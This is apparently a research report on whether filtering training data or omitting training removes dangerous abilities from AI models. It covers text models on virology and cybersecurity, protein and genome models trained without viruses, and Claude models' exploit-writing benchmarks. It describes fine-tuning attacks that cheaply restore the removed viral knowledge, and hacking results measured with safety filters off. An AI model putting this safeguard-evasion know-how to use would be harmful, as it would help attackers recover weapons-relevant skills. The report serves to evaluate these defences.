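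Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The modules again performed about as well as filtering. The module method needed one training run, whereas filtering needed five, one for each version of the model. The researchers could also switch on several modules at once without losing performance, so four modules could in principle give 16 versions.

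The modules had a clear advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data and treated the unlabelled text as harmless when filtering, which left a lot of restricted text in the training set. The filtered model's ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a version of the modular model with smaller modules. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

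A ratio of 0.60 is a slowdown of 1.7, far smaller than 7,000, but the two measurements are not directly comparable, partly because Roland and colleagues followed one training run while Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes. The amount of restricted text also differed greatly. Each restricted subject made up only 0.25% of Roland and colleagues' data, so the unfiltered model had little chance to gain an advantage. The educational web pages in the general data presumably also discuss viruses and computer security, and the models could learn from those pages regardless of which modules were on.

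Roland and colleagues tested a much weaker attack than O'Brien and colleagues did. They fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens for each restricted subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtered models. The switch also protects the knowledge only while the developer controls the weights, so the developer would have to delete the restricted modules before an open-weight release.

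### What else the filters removed

Filtering is most likely to weaken abilities close to the domain being removed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in harmless chemistry and biology. Their mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

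O'Brien and colleagues report no net loss of ability outside biology, but overall averages can easily hide a loss in biology. They used MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, and only four of its 57 subjects are closely related to biology. A drop of 10 points in each of the four would lower the average across subjects by only 0.7 points.

They therefore scored high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the threat questions. That is reasonable for measuring whether the filter works, but the score doesn't reflect any loss of ordinary virology knowledge, which would probably matter to a medical student.

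The removed documents suggest that this drawback could be considerable. The word list included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are common in harmless medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a small random sample of the documents that the list and classifier together removed from the final part of the training data. The sample included a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B.

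Other documents in the sample had little or nothing to do with biology. One was a news report about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and another was a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The filter also removed a question about protecting software from reverse engineering and French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the translations caused the classifier to make an error because it was trained only on English.

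Losing a few basketball articles will hardly weaken a model trained on 550 billion tokens, but losses matter more if they cluster in one subject. A model that has seen few documents about the pandemic might do worse on its economic or social history, and the general tests were not designed to detect that. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss, but they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

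### Does medicine stand in for more dangerous subjects?

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment probably makes filtering look more selective than it would be for weapons knowledge. They tried to separate the whole field of medicine, in which they included virology, immunology and human physiology, from neighbouring fields, and removed useful material along with anything dangerous. A developer worried about biological weapons would want to remove only a small part of virology, and the experiment didn't test whether a filter can do that.

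The virology experiments are closer to the real danger, but they have a similar problem. Roland and colleagues put virology papers in general into their restricted module, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed ordinary research on infections. These experiments show that developers can remove much of a field, but they don't show that developers can pick out its dangerous parts. Roland and colleagues warn that if a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, they may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method. Their modules avoid some of this difficulty by giving trusted users the whole subject back, so the removal doesn't have to be precise.

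The forget domain also has to consist mainly of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique. They don't expect it to work as well for tendencies such as writing insults, which require no special knowledge. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can still learn to refuse requests in a filtered subject. The WMDP questions measure whether a model knows relevant facts, not whether it could guide someone through the practical work.

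Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module was also broad. They trained it on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, so switching it off would affect defenders as well as attackers.

Scale is the other big difference between these experiments and commercial systems. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered 53% of the full set of threat questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 72%. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, and Roland and colleagues found the same in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues think this is because small models mostly learn general language, which filtering leaves intact, while larger ones also learn details that appear only in the removed text.

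The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt.

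## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

Some AI models train on proteins or DNA instead of text. The developers of two prominent ones, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left viruses out of the training data to make the models harder to use for designing dangerous viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this kind of filter by training models with and without viral data. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and reversing it took few resources.

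### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The research organisation Biohub explains in *ESM3* that the model learns by predicting hidden parts of each protein from the rest.

For a protein with $n$ amino acids, a common measure of error hides one position at a time:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid \text{all other positions}).$$

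This is like the prediction loss for text, except that the model can use the letters on both sides of the gap. A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a loss of about 3.0. A loss of 1.05 means the model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability of about 35%.

These probabilities are useful because evolution tends to eliminate proteins that don't work. The sequences that survive therefore contain information about which changes a protein can tolerate. To estimate the effect of replacing amino acid $a$ with amino acid $b$, researchers hide the position and compare the two probabilities:

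$$s = \log p(b) - \log p(a).$$

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 60% and the replacement 3%, the score is −3.0, and the mutation probably damages the protein. Researchers have used such models to predict the clinical effects of mutations and to improve antibodies. According to Biohub, BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned one on Covid spike proteins, and the resulting model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

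The same skill could help someone find changes that make a virus more dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites the ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of pandemic viruses as a "capability of concern". Refusal training does little to prevent this, because someone can ask a protein model to complete a sequence without revealing what it is for. Developers also typically release these models with open weights, so the training data is one of the few places to intervene.

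### The choices made for ESM3-open and Evo 2

ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters and is the open-weight member of a family whose largest model has 98 billion. In the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) say they filtered ESM3-open's training data because earlier research had linked a protein model's performance to the number of similar sequences it was trained on.

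ESM3's developers compiled a list of about four million viral sequences. A second list covered organisms on the US government's register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and included 147,000 non-viral sequences. The developers then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that matched either list. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, so the filter removed less than half a percent of the data. Users can also steer ESM3 with keywords that describe what a protein does, and the developers deleted 14% of these keywords because they were linked to viruses or toxins.

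To measure the effect, Hayes and colleagues trained a second model on unfiltered data with the same amount of computing. They tested both models on published experiments in which laboratories had made many versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The score is the rank correlation between a model's predictions and the measurements, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Filtering lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for others. Predictions from a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another also score about 0.17, without using any information about the protein's family.

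The filter had a smaller effect on predictions of viral proteins' three-dimensional shapes, where accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Viral proteins fold by the same physics as other proteins, so a model can probably learn much about their shapes from cellular proteins.

A model trained without viral data can still represent viral proteins differently from cellular ones. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that a simple classifier could separate the two using only ESM3-open's internal representations. They suggest this works because viral proteins fit the patterns of cellular proteins poorly. Recognising a viral protein is much easier than predicting which mutations it will tolerate, and it may be useful for screening suspicious sequences.

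Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the model without viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others). They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They wanted to release the model openly without spreading the ability to design viruses that make people ill.

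The resulting model is bad at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the developers tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. They warn that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

These results don't show how much of the weakness comes from the filter because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with viruses in its training data. It might still have done badly, since viruses are a small part of most biological datasets. Bigot and colleagues counted 119 groups of similar cellular proteins for every viral group in the database used to train the ESM models.

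Viral proteins also seem to be harder to predict for reasons other than rarity. Bigot and colleagues tested a 600-million-parameter model that had trained on some viruses. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids it rates as equally likely at each position. The median was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. Even for cellular proteins added to the database after the model was trained, the median was only 5.3. One likely reason is that viruses evolve under different pressures from cells.

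### A controlled comparison at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, to train models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on data from UniRef50, a public database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group.

They tried four filters. Each filter in the table removes everything that the filters below it remove, and more.

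| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The two narrowest filters remove whole families of viruses, so they would remove a virus that infects only cats if another virus in its family infects people. Because of the cost, Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest model only without filtering and with each of the two widest filters.

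They used three tests. The hidden-letter test measures the loss defined above on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins kept out of training. The mutation test uses the same laboratory experiments that Hayes and colleagues used, 31 on viral proteins and 186 on others.

The contact test measures how well a model captures a protein's folded shape. Folding can bring together amino acids that are far apart in the chain. A simple classifier predicts which pairs touch from the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each position influences the others. For a protein with 200 amino acids, the test takes the 200 pairs that the classifier rates most likely to touch, considering only pairs at least 24 positions apart. The score is the share of these that touch in the measured structure.

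### Larger models lose more

The table shows how removing all viruses changed performance on viral proteins. A higher loss is worse, and so is a lower mutation score.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

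At the largest size, the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model does. The changes in the mutation score are statistically significant only for the two largest models. In the contact test, the share of correct pairs falls by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. At every model size, the filtered model's loss on them stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. In the contact test, the two largest filtered models scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher on these proteins.

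Filtering lowers performance on viruses more in larger models, because unfiltered models improve faster with size than filtered ones do. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the mutation score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231). The gap between filtered and unfiltered language models also widens with size. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 genome models in *ViroBench* and found that diverse training data mattered more than size for viral tasks.

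The filtered models therefore still got better at ranking viral mutations as they grew. The largest one outperformed the smallest unfiltered model, although it had trained on no viral proteins. It kept about 36% of the improvement from scale, with a wide plausible range of 13% to 60%. The filter slows the growth of this ability, but a developer who uses it can't assume that the ability will stay at the level of a small model.

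Some of the remaining ability comes from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. Removing the viruses alone raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by 0.173, and when Maiwald and colleagues also removed the similar proteins, it rose by another 0.086. For the 8-million-parameter model, the extra rise was only 0.0005. As with PaLM's translations, related material seems to matter more to large models.

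Removing the similar proteins discarded about 1.9 million non-viral sequences, yet average performance on non-viral proteins again barely changed. As with the general tests of filtered language models, that average could hide a decline concentrated in the discarded kinds of protein. These make up about 4% of the non-viral data, so if loss rose by 0.15 on them alone, the average over a random sample would rise by only 0.006, which would be within the variation that Maiwald and colleagues report.

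Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences between sizes could partly reflect chance, although the damage to performance on the hidden-letter test increased at every step up in size. They also tested only one model design. The result for ESM3-open, which has a different design, offers some support. That model has 1.4 billion parameters and lost 0.11 on the mutation test, which is between the losses of Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models.

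The models trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably increase the filter's effect. At 650 million parameters, the gap in viral loss between models trained with and without viruses grew from 0.038 after 25,000 steps to 0.107 after 150,000. But ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on models that look up similar proteins while making a prediction. None of their tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm, and they know of no established way to convert these scores into biological risk.

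### One family accounts for most of the loss

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, made up about 3% of the proteins that the all-virus filter removed and 18% of the viral proteins in the hidden-letter test, but they accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's increase in loss. This implies that loss rose by roughly 0.75 for retroviral proteins and 0.05 for other viral proteins. Filtering therefore roughly halved the typical probability of the correct amino acid for retroviruses and lowered it by about 5% for the rest.

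The average of 0.173 therefore depends heavily on which viruses are in the test. If retroviruses had made up 3% of the test, the same share as in the removed data, the average would have been closer to 0.07.

Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a loss of 1.05 compared with 1.64 for the next-best family. Filtering raised the loss on retroviruses to about 1.8, a typical level for the model on a virus family. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern across 30 groups of viruses, where filtering tended to worsen predictions most for the groups that the large unfiltered models had predicted best.

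The reason the unfiltered models performed so well on retroviruses is less clear. Bigot and colleagues noticed the same strength in newer ESM models and point out that many retroviral proteins have relatives in cells. For example, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy RNA into DNA also occurs in mobile pieces of animal and plant genomes. A model could therefore learn something about retroviral proteins from cellular data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the all-virus filter left those relatives in the training data and retroviral performance still collapsed. Perhaps the relatives help a large model learn retroviral proteins, but it still needs the viral sequences to learn the details.

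The mutation test gave a similar result. Scores for retroviruses fell by 0.342 on average across six experiments, and this was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop. Scores for the family that includes influenza fell by 0.018 across nine experiments. Filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well a virus or its protein does its job) more than predictions of whether a protein holds its shape. This fits the small drop in the accuracy of ESM3-open's predictions of protein shapes, since holding a shape depends more on rules that all proteins share.

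As in Anthropic's experiment, filtering could remove little capability where the unfiltered model had little to begin with. Bigot and colleagues found that most proteins from the influenza and herpes families remained hard to predict even for a 6-billion-parameter model trained on viruses. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter model, removing all viruses from the training data raised the loss by 0.36 for human-infecting families outside official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.07 for listed pathogens other than influenza A. The average result is therefore a poor guide to the filter's effect on the viruses that worry governments most. Filtering could remove more capability from a future model that would otherwise learn more about those viruses.

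### Controlling specific data

Narrower filters removed only the virus families that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes. At 650 million parameters, these filters mostly hurt predictions for the removed families and left those for other viruses largely unaffected. The biggest exceptions were families with few test proteins, so their estimates are unreliable.

Unlike the image models that could still draw a child after a filter had removed most pictures of children, Maiwald and colleagues' models apparently needed data on a particular virus family to perform well on it. Data on other viruses was a poor substitute. This result supports the profile claim for this kind of model, at least in a limited form, because the models' strengths depended on which viruses were in their data, though the models still improved generally with scale.

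Filtering alone doesn't protect an open-weight model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the lost performance costs less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. This estimate excludes the work of finding suitable sequences, but most of the relevant ones are already public. They conclude that protecting such models may also require controlling access to the models or the data.

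Data controls would be more attractive if they could be narrow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit that favours tiered access, says a key open question is whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or much more. Maiwald and colleagues' results support starting narrow. In their models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as much data as the human-virus filter but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Both filters remove retroviruses, which probably explains much of this result, so the ratio might differ for another set of viruses.

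Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels of access to pathogen data. The level depends on what the data could teach a model:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
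| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which hosts they infect | Only for users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Only for approved uses |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known strains | Only after screening in advance |

For the top two levels, they want researchers to bring their code to the data in secure computing environments, which only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, although not for training large AI models. The operators would also stop users from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

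The proposal covers only newly created data, because sequences that are already public can't be recalled. In the United States, Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system would work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopted similar rules.

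The most obvious drawback of data access controls is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a post from March 2026, considers how the system would have worked in the first days of the outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That should help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the earliest data may come sooner, when a few days can matter a great deal.

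The levels also rest on two assumptions about how models learn. The first is that data mainly teaches abilities closely related to its content. Maiwald and colleagues' family-by-family results support this, though the evidence isn't fully independent because Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both papers. The second is that experimental results, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus, are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if large models can learn enough that way. Maiwald and colleagues removed only sequences, so they didn't measure how much more a model would learn from the experimental data that the strictest levels are meant to protect.

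## Cyber skill in models that were not trained for it

Hacking may be the hardest harmful ability to remove from a model, because it relies on much the same skills as ordinary programming. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5 was still far better than Opus 4.8 at attacking software. It was worse than Mythos 5, a restricted model Anthropic had released six weeks earlier, and the missing training may partly explain why.

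### What Anthropic left out

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Working exploits are more useful to attackers, although defenders sometimes write them to check how serious a flaw is.

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at writing exploits. About a week later, Anthropic released the less capable Opus 4.7 to the public. The company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" that model's cyber capabilities during training, but did not describe those efforts or say how well they worked. A writer for ITPro could not remember any developer trying to weaken one of its leading models before.

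Opus 4.8 followed in May and Opus 5 in July. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks.

Post-training can include practice on tasks such as fixing a bug until every test passes. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of this practice, but it did not say that it had removed writing about security from the pretraining data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the training data included public web pages and went through some filtering, but the card doesn't list security among the topics filtered out. Opus 5 has therefore probably learned from a great deal of text about hacking. Roland and colleagues confined what a model learned from security papers to a removable module, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this.

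Anthropic says it did not "deliberately" train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which does not rule out accidental practice. An ordinary programming task, for example, can involve finding out why a program crashes or misuses memory.

### Five tests of hacking skill

Anthropic ran its tests with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off:

- **Firefox 147** starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the browser's usual defences. The model has to turn one of them into a working exploit.
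- **OSS-Fuzz** asks the model to find a vulnerability in open-source software without hints, then exploit it as far as it can. The score runs from 0.2 for causing a crash to 1 for taking control of the program.
- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model earns up to 16 "flags" for the stages between reaching a flaw and running any code it likes.
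- **CyScenarioBench** tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated organisation with employees and security monitoring. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.
- **ExploitGym** has 869 known vulnerabilities in applications, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model has to write a working exploit within a time limit.

The system card for Opus 5 reports these results for the first four:

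| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success in 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
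| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

(Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz as 61.5%. That appears to be a mistake, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model scored nothing.)

On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task. One weakness of this test is that each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended vulnerability.

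Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found vulnerabilities about equally often on OSS-Fuzz, but Mythos 5 was better at exploiting them. The difference was clearer on Firefox, where Opus 5 turned 60% of the attempts that at least partly succeeded into full exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also takes the similar partial scores on Firefox as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. But the Firefox test supplies the crashes, so it is weak evidence of that ability. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence, although scores on it may be close to their practical maximum. The three strongest models were within four points of each other, with Mythos Preview scoring on 76.7% of the targets, and the remaining targets may be very hard.

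If Opus 5 is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them, that suits defenders. Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters block exploit writing and searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic expects these filters to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, a public model with the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards.

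Refusals probably don't explain much of the gap on Firefox, since Opus 5 at least partly succeeded in 87% of its attempts. Filters can have a far larger effect than the differences in the table. Opus 4.8 scored zero on Firefox with its default safeguards on, but at least partly succeeded in 69% of attempts without them.

### The case that omitted training caused the gap

Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at much ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a programming test. It also beat Mythos 5 on three of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, including making code for AI chips run faster, and did worse on two others. But it wrote 90 fewer full exploits for Firefox than Mythos 5 did.

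If the two models differ mainly in whether they practised cyber tasks, the lack of practice would explain why one is so much worse at exploits. It would also be a good example of selective weakening, because that model kept its programming skill. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly attributes part of the gap to Anthropic's decision to avoid cyber training.

This explanation works only if Mythos 5 had cyber training that Opus 5 lacked and no other difference between the models accounts for the gap. Neither is clear from what Anthropic has published.

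### Was Mythos trained to hack?

By contrast, Anthropic reported strong cyber skills in the first Mythos model and said it had not explicitly trained the model for them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's post, as quoted on Harshit Rathod's website (2026), calls these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

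Not everyone believes this. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) speculates that Mythos was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, meaning practice with rewards for success. This guess is based on the size of the improvement, not on inside information. It is still reasonable, since such practice has greatly improved models in other areas of programming.

Anthropic describes the training data and post-training of Mythos 5 in the same general terms as for the Opus models. It doesn't say in its account of the cyber tests whether the model practised similar tasks. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill probably came from general capability. The lack of such a statement for Mythos 5 could be weak evidence that it did have cyber training.

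If neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 had deliberate cyber training, omitting it can't explain why one is better. But Anthropic's statements could still be compatible with that explanation. For example, Mythos 5 may have practised tasks that Mythos Preview didn't. Or "not explicitly trained" may only mean that hacking was never a goal, even though training included some security exercises, which Anthropic may have removed for Opus 5.

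### A larger model, or a more reliable one

The two models may also differ in size. The AI newsletter *The Batch* lists the parameter count and architecture of both as undisclosed (Opus 5 in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Mythos 5 in *Behold Mythos!*). Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which suggests that Mythos 5 is larger, although a company can also charge more for a better product.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was also behind Mythos 5 in biology research, particularly on long autonomous tasks, and it doesn't attribute that gap to omitted training. Whatever made Mythos 5 better at biology might also have made it better at exploits.

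One possible explanation is reliability over many steps. An exploit takes many steps, so small differences in reliability at each step can lead to large differences in how often a model finishes. Suppose that an attempt on the Firefox test needs ten more independent steps after its first partial success. (The number is invented, and real models can go back and correct mistakes.) Opus 5's completion rate of 60% would then mean that it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, while Mythos 5's rate of 98% would mean 99.8%. On an easier task with only two steps, the gap would be much smaller, with success rates of 90% and 99.6%.

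So a large gap between models on exploits doesn't have to come from training specifically in writing them. But the models in this example would still differ substantially in reliability, with Opus 5 failing at about one step in 20 and Mythos 5 at one in 500. Practice on cyber tasks is one way a model could become that much more reliable at these particular steps.

### Why the gap disappears on simulated networks

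The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally good at attacking simulated networks. Each network has planted weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to move through several machines to reach a goal.

Opus 5 completed an attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10. Neither model finished an attack on a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt there, one step further than Mythos 5, but completed fewer steps on average. Neither model completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, though Opus 5 got further on average.

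The samples are small. If both models had a true success rate of 70% on The Last Ones, their success counts in ten attempts each would differ by two or more nearly half the time. The institute also tested early versions of both models, not the ones Anthropic released.

These attacks probably depend more on exploring a network and combining known weaknesses than on writing difficult exploits for a modern browser. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that it did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, but in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench it averaged 4.44 flags, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, mentions sceptics who used GPT-5.5's strong results on several cyber tests to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated how good Mythos was, but a model can match Mythos Preview on some tests and still be far behind on others.

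An easy test can hide a large difference in skill between models. Mythos 5 wrote ten times as many full exploits for Firefox as Opus 4.8 did, but the two scored close together on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym as too easy.

CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well. It also tests long attacks on networks, but Mythos 5 was clearly ahead on it (47.0% to 33.7%). This may be because CyScenarioBench's simulated organisations monitor for intruders and respond, while AISI's networks have no active defenders. The gap could also be partly chance, since the benchmark has only nine challenges.

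AISI judged that both models can attack small company networks with weak security once they have access. Whatever Anthropic left out of Opus 5's training doesn't seem to have prevented that.

### What improved without cyber training

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 avoids the uncertainty about how Anthropic trained Mythos. Neither practised cyber tasks, according to Anthropic, so the improvement between them must have come from something else. One way to judge its size is to ask how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 it covered:

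$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{Opus 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}{\text{Mythos 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}.$$

For full exploits on Firefox, this is $(131-22)/(221-22)$, or 55%.

| Measure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any score | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average flags | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 41% |
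| OSS-Fuzz, top score | 31% |

On four of the six measures, general progress over eight weeks closed more than half of the gap. The rest of the gap is a rough upper limit on how much cyber training contributed to Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5, assuming Mythos 5 had no offsetting disadvantage. The actual contribution could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

An ability can grow this way because the skills it requires are also useful for other tasks. To fix a difficult bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out why the program fails, tries something and uses the result to decide what to try next. Writing an exploit takes the same skills with a different goal. A model that practises these skills on bugs may be able to combine them with what it learned about hacking in pretraining, much as an image model can combine concepts it has seen only separately. The Decoder reports that AISI also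 sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

Some of the improvement may come from newer pretraining data instead. Opus 5's data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox vulnerabilities in the test, so the data could include public discussion of them. The ExploitBench vulnerabilities are public too. CyScenarioBench is less exposed to this problem because its makers wrote the challenges from scratch and keep them private. Opus 5 also improved on CyScenarioBench, but by less than on the Firefox test or ExploitBench.

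Cyber skill can vary widely among models without targeted cyber training. Sonnet 5 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, a tenth as many as Opus 5. Developers therefore can't tell how dangerous a model will be just from leaving cyber tasks out of its training.

### A weakness that lasted a few months

Opus 4.7, on which Anthropic had experimented with reducing cyber skill, wrote 3 full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 wrote 22 and Opus 5 wrote 131, all within about three months. On OSS-Fuzz, however, Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6, while Opus 4.7 reached 0.8 on three targets. Still, over the three releases, efforts to hold back cyber skill clearly didn't keep it low.

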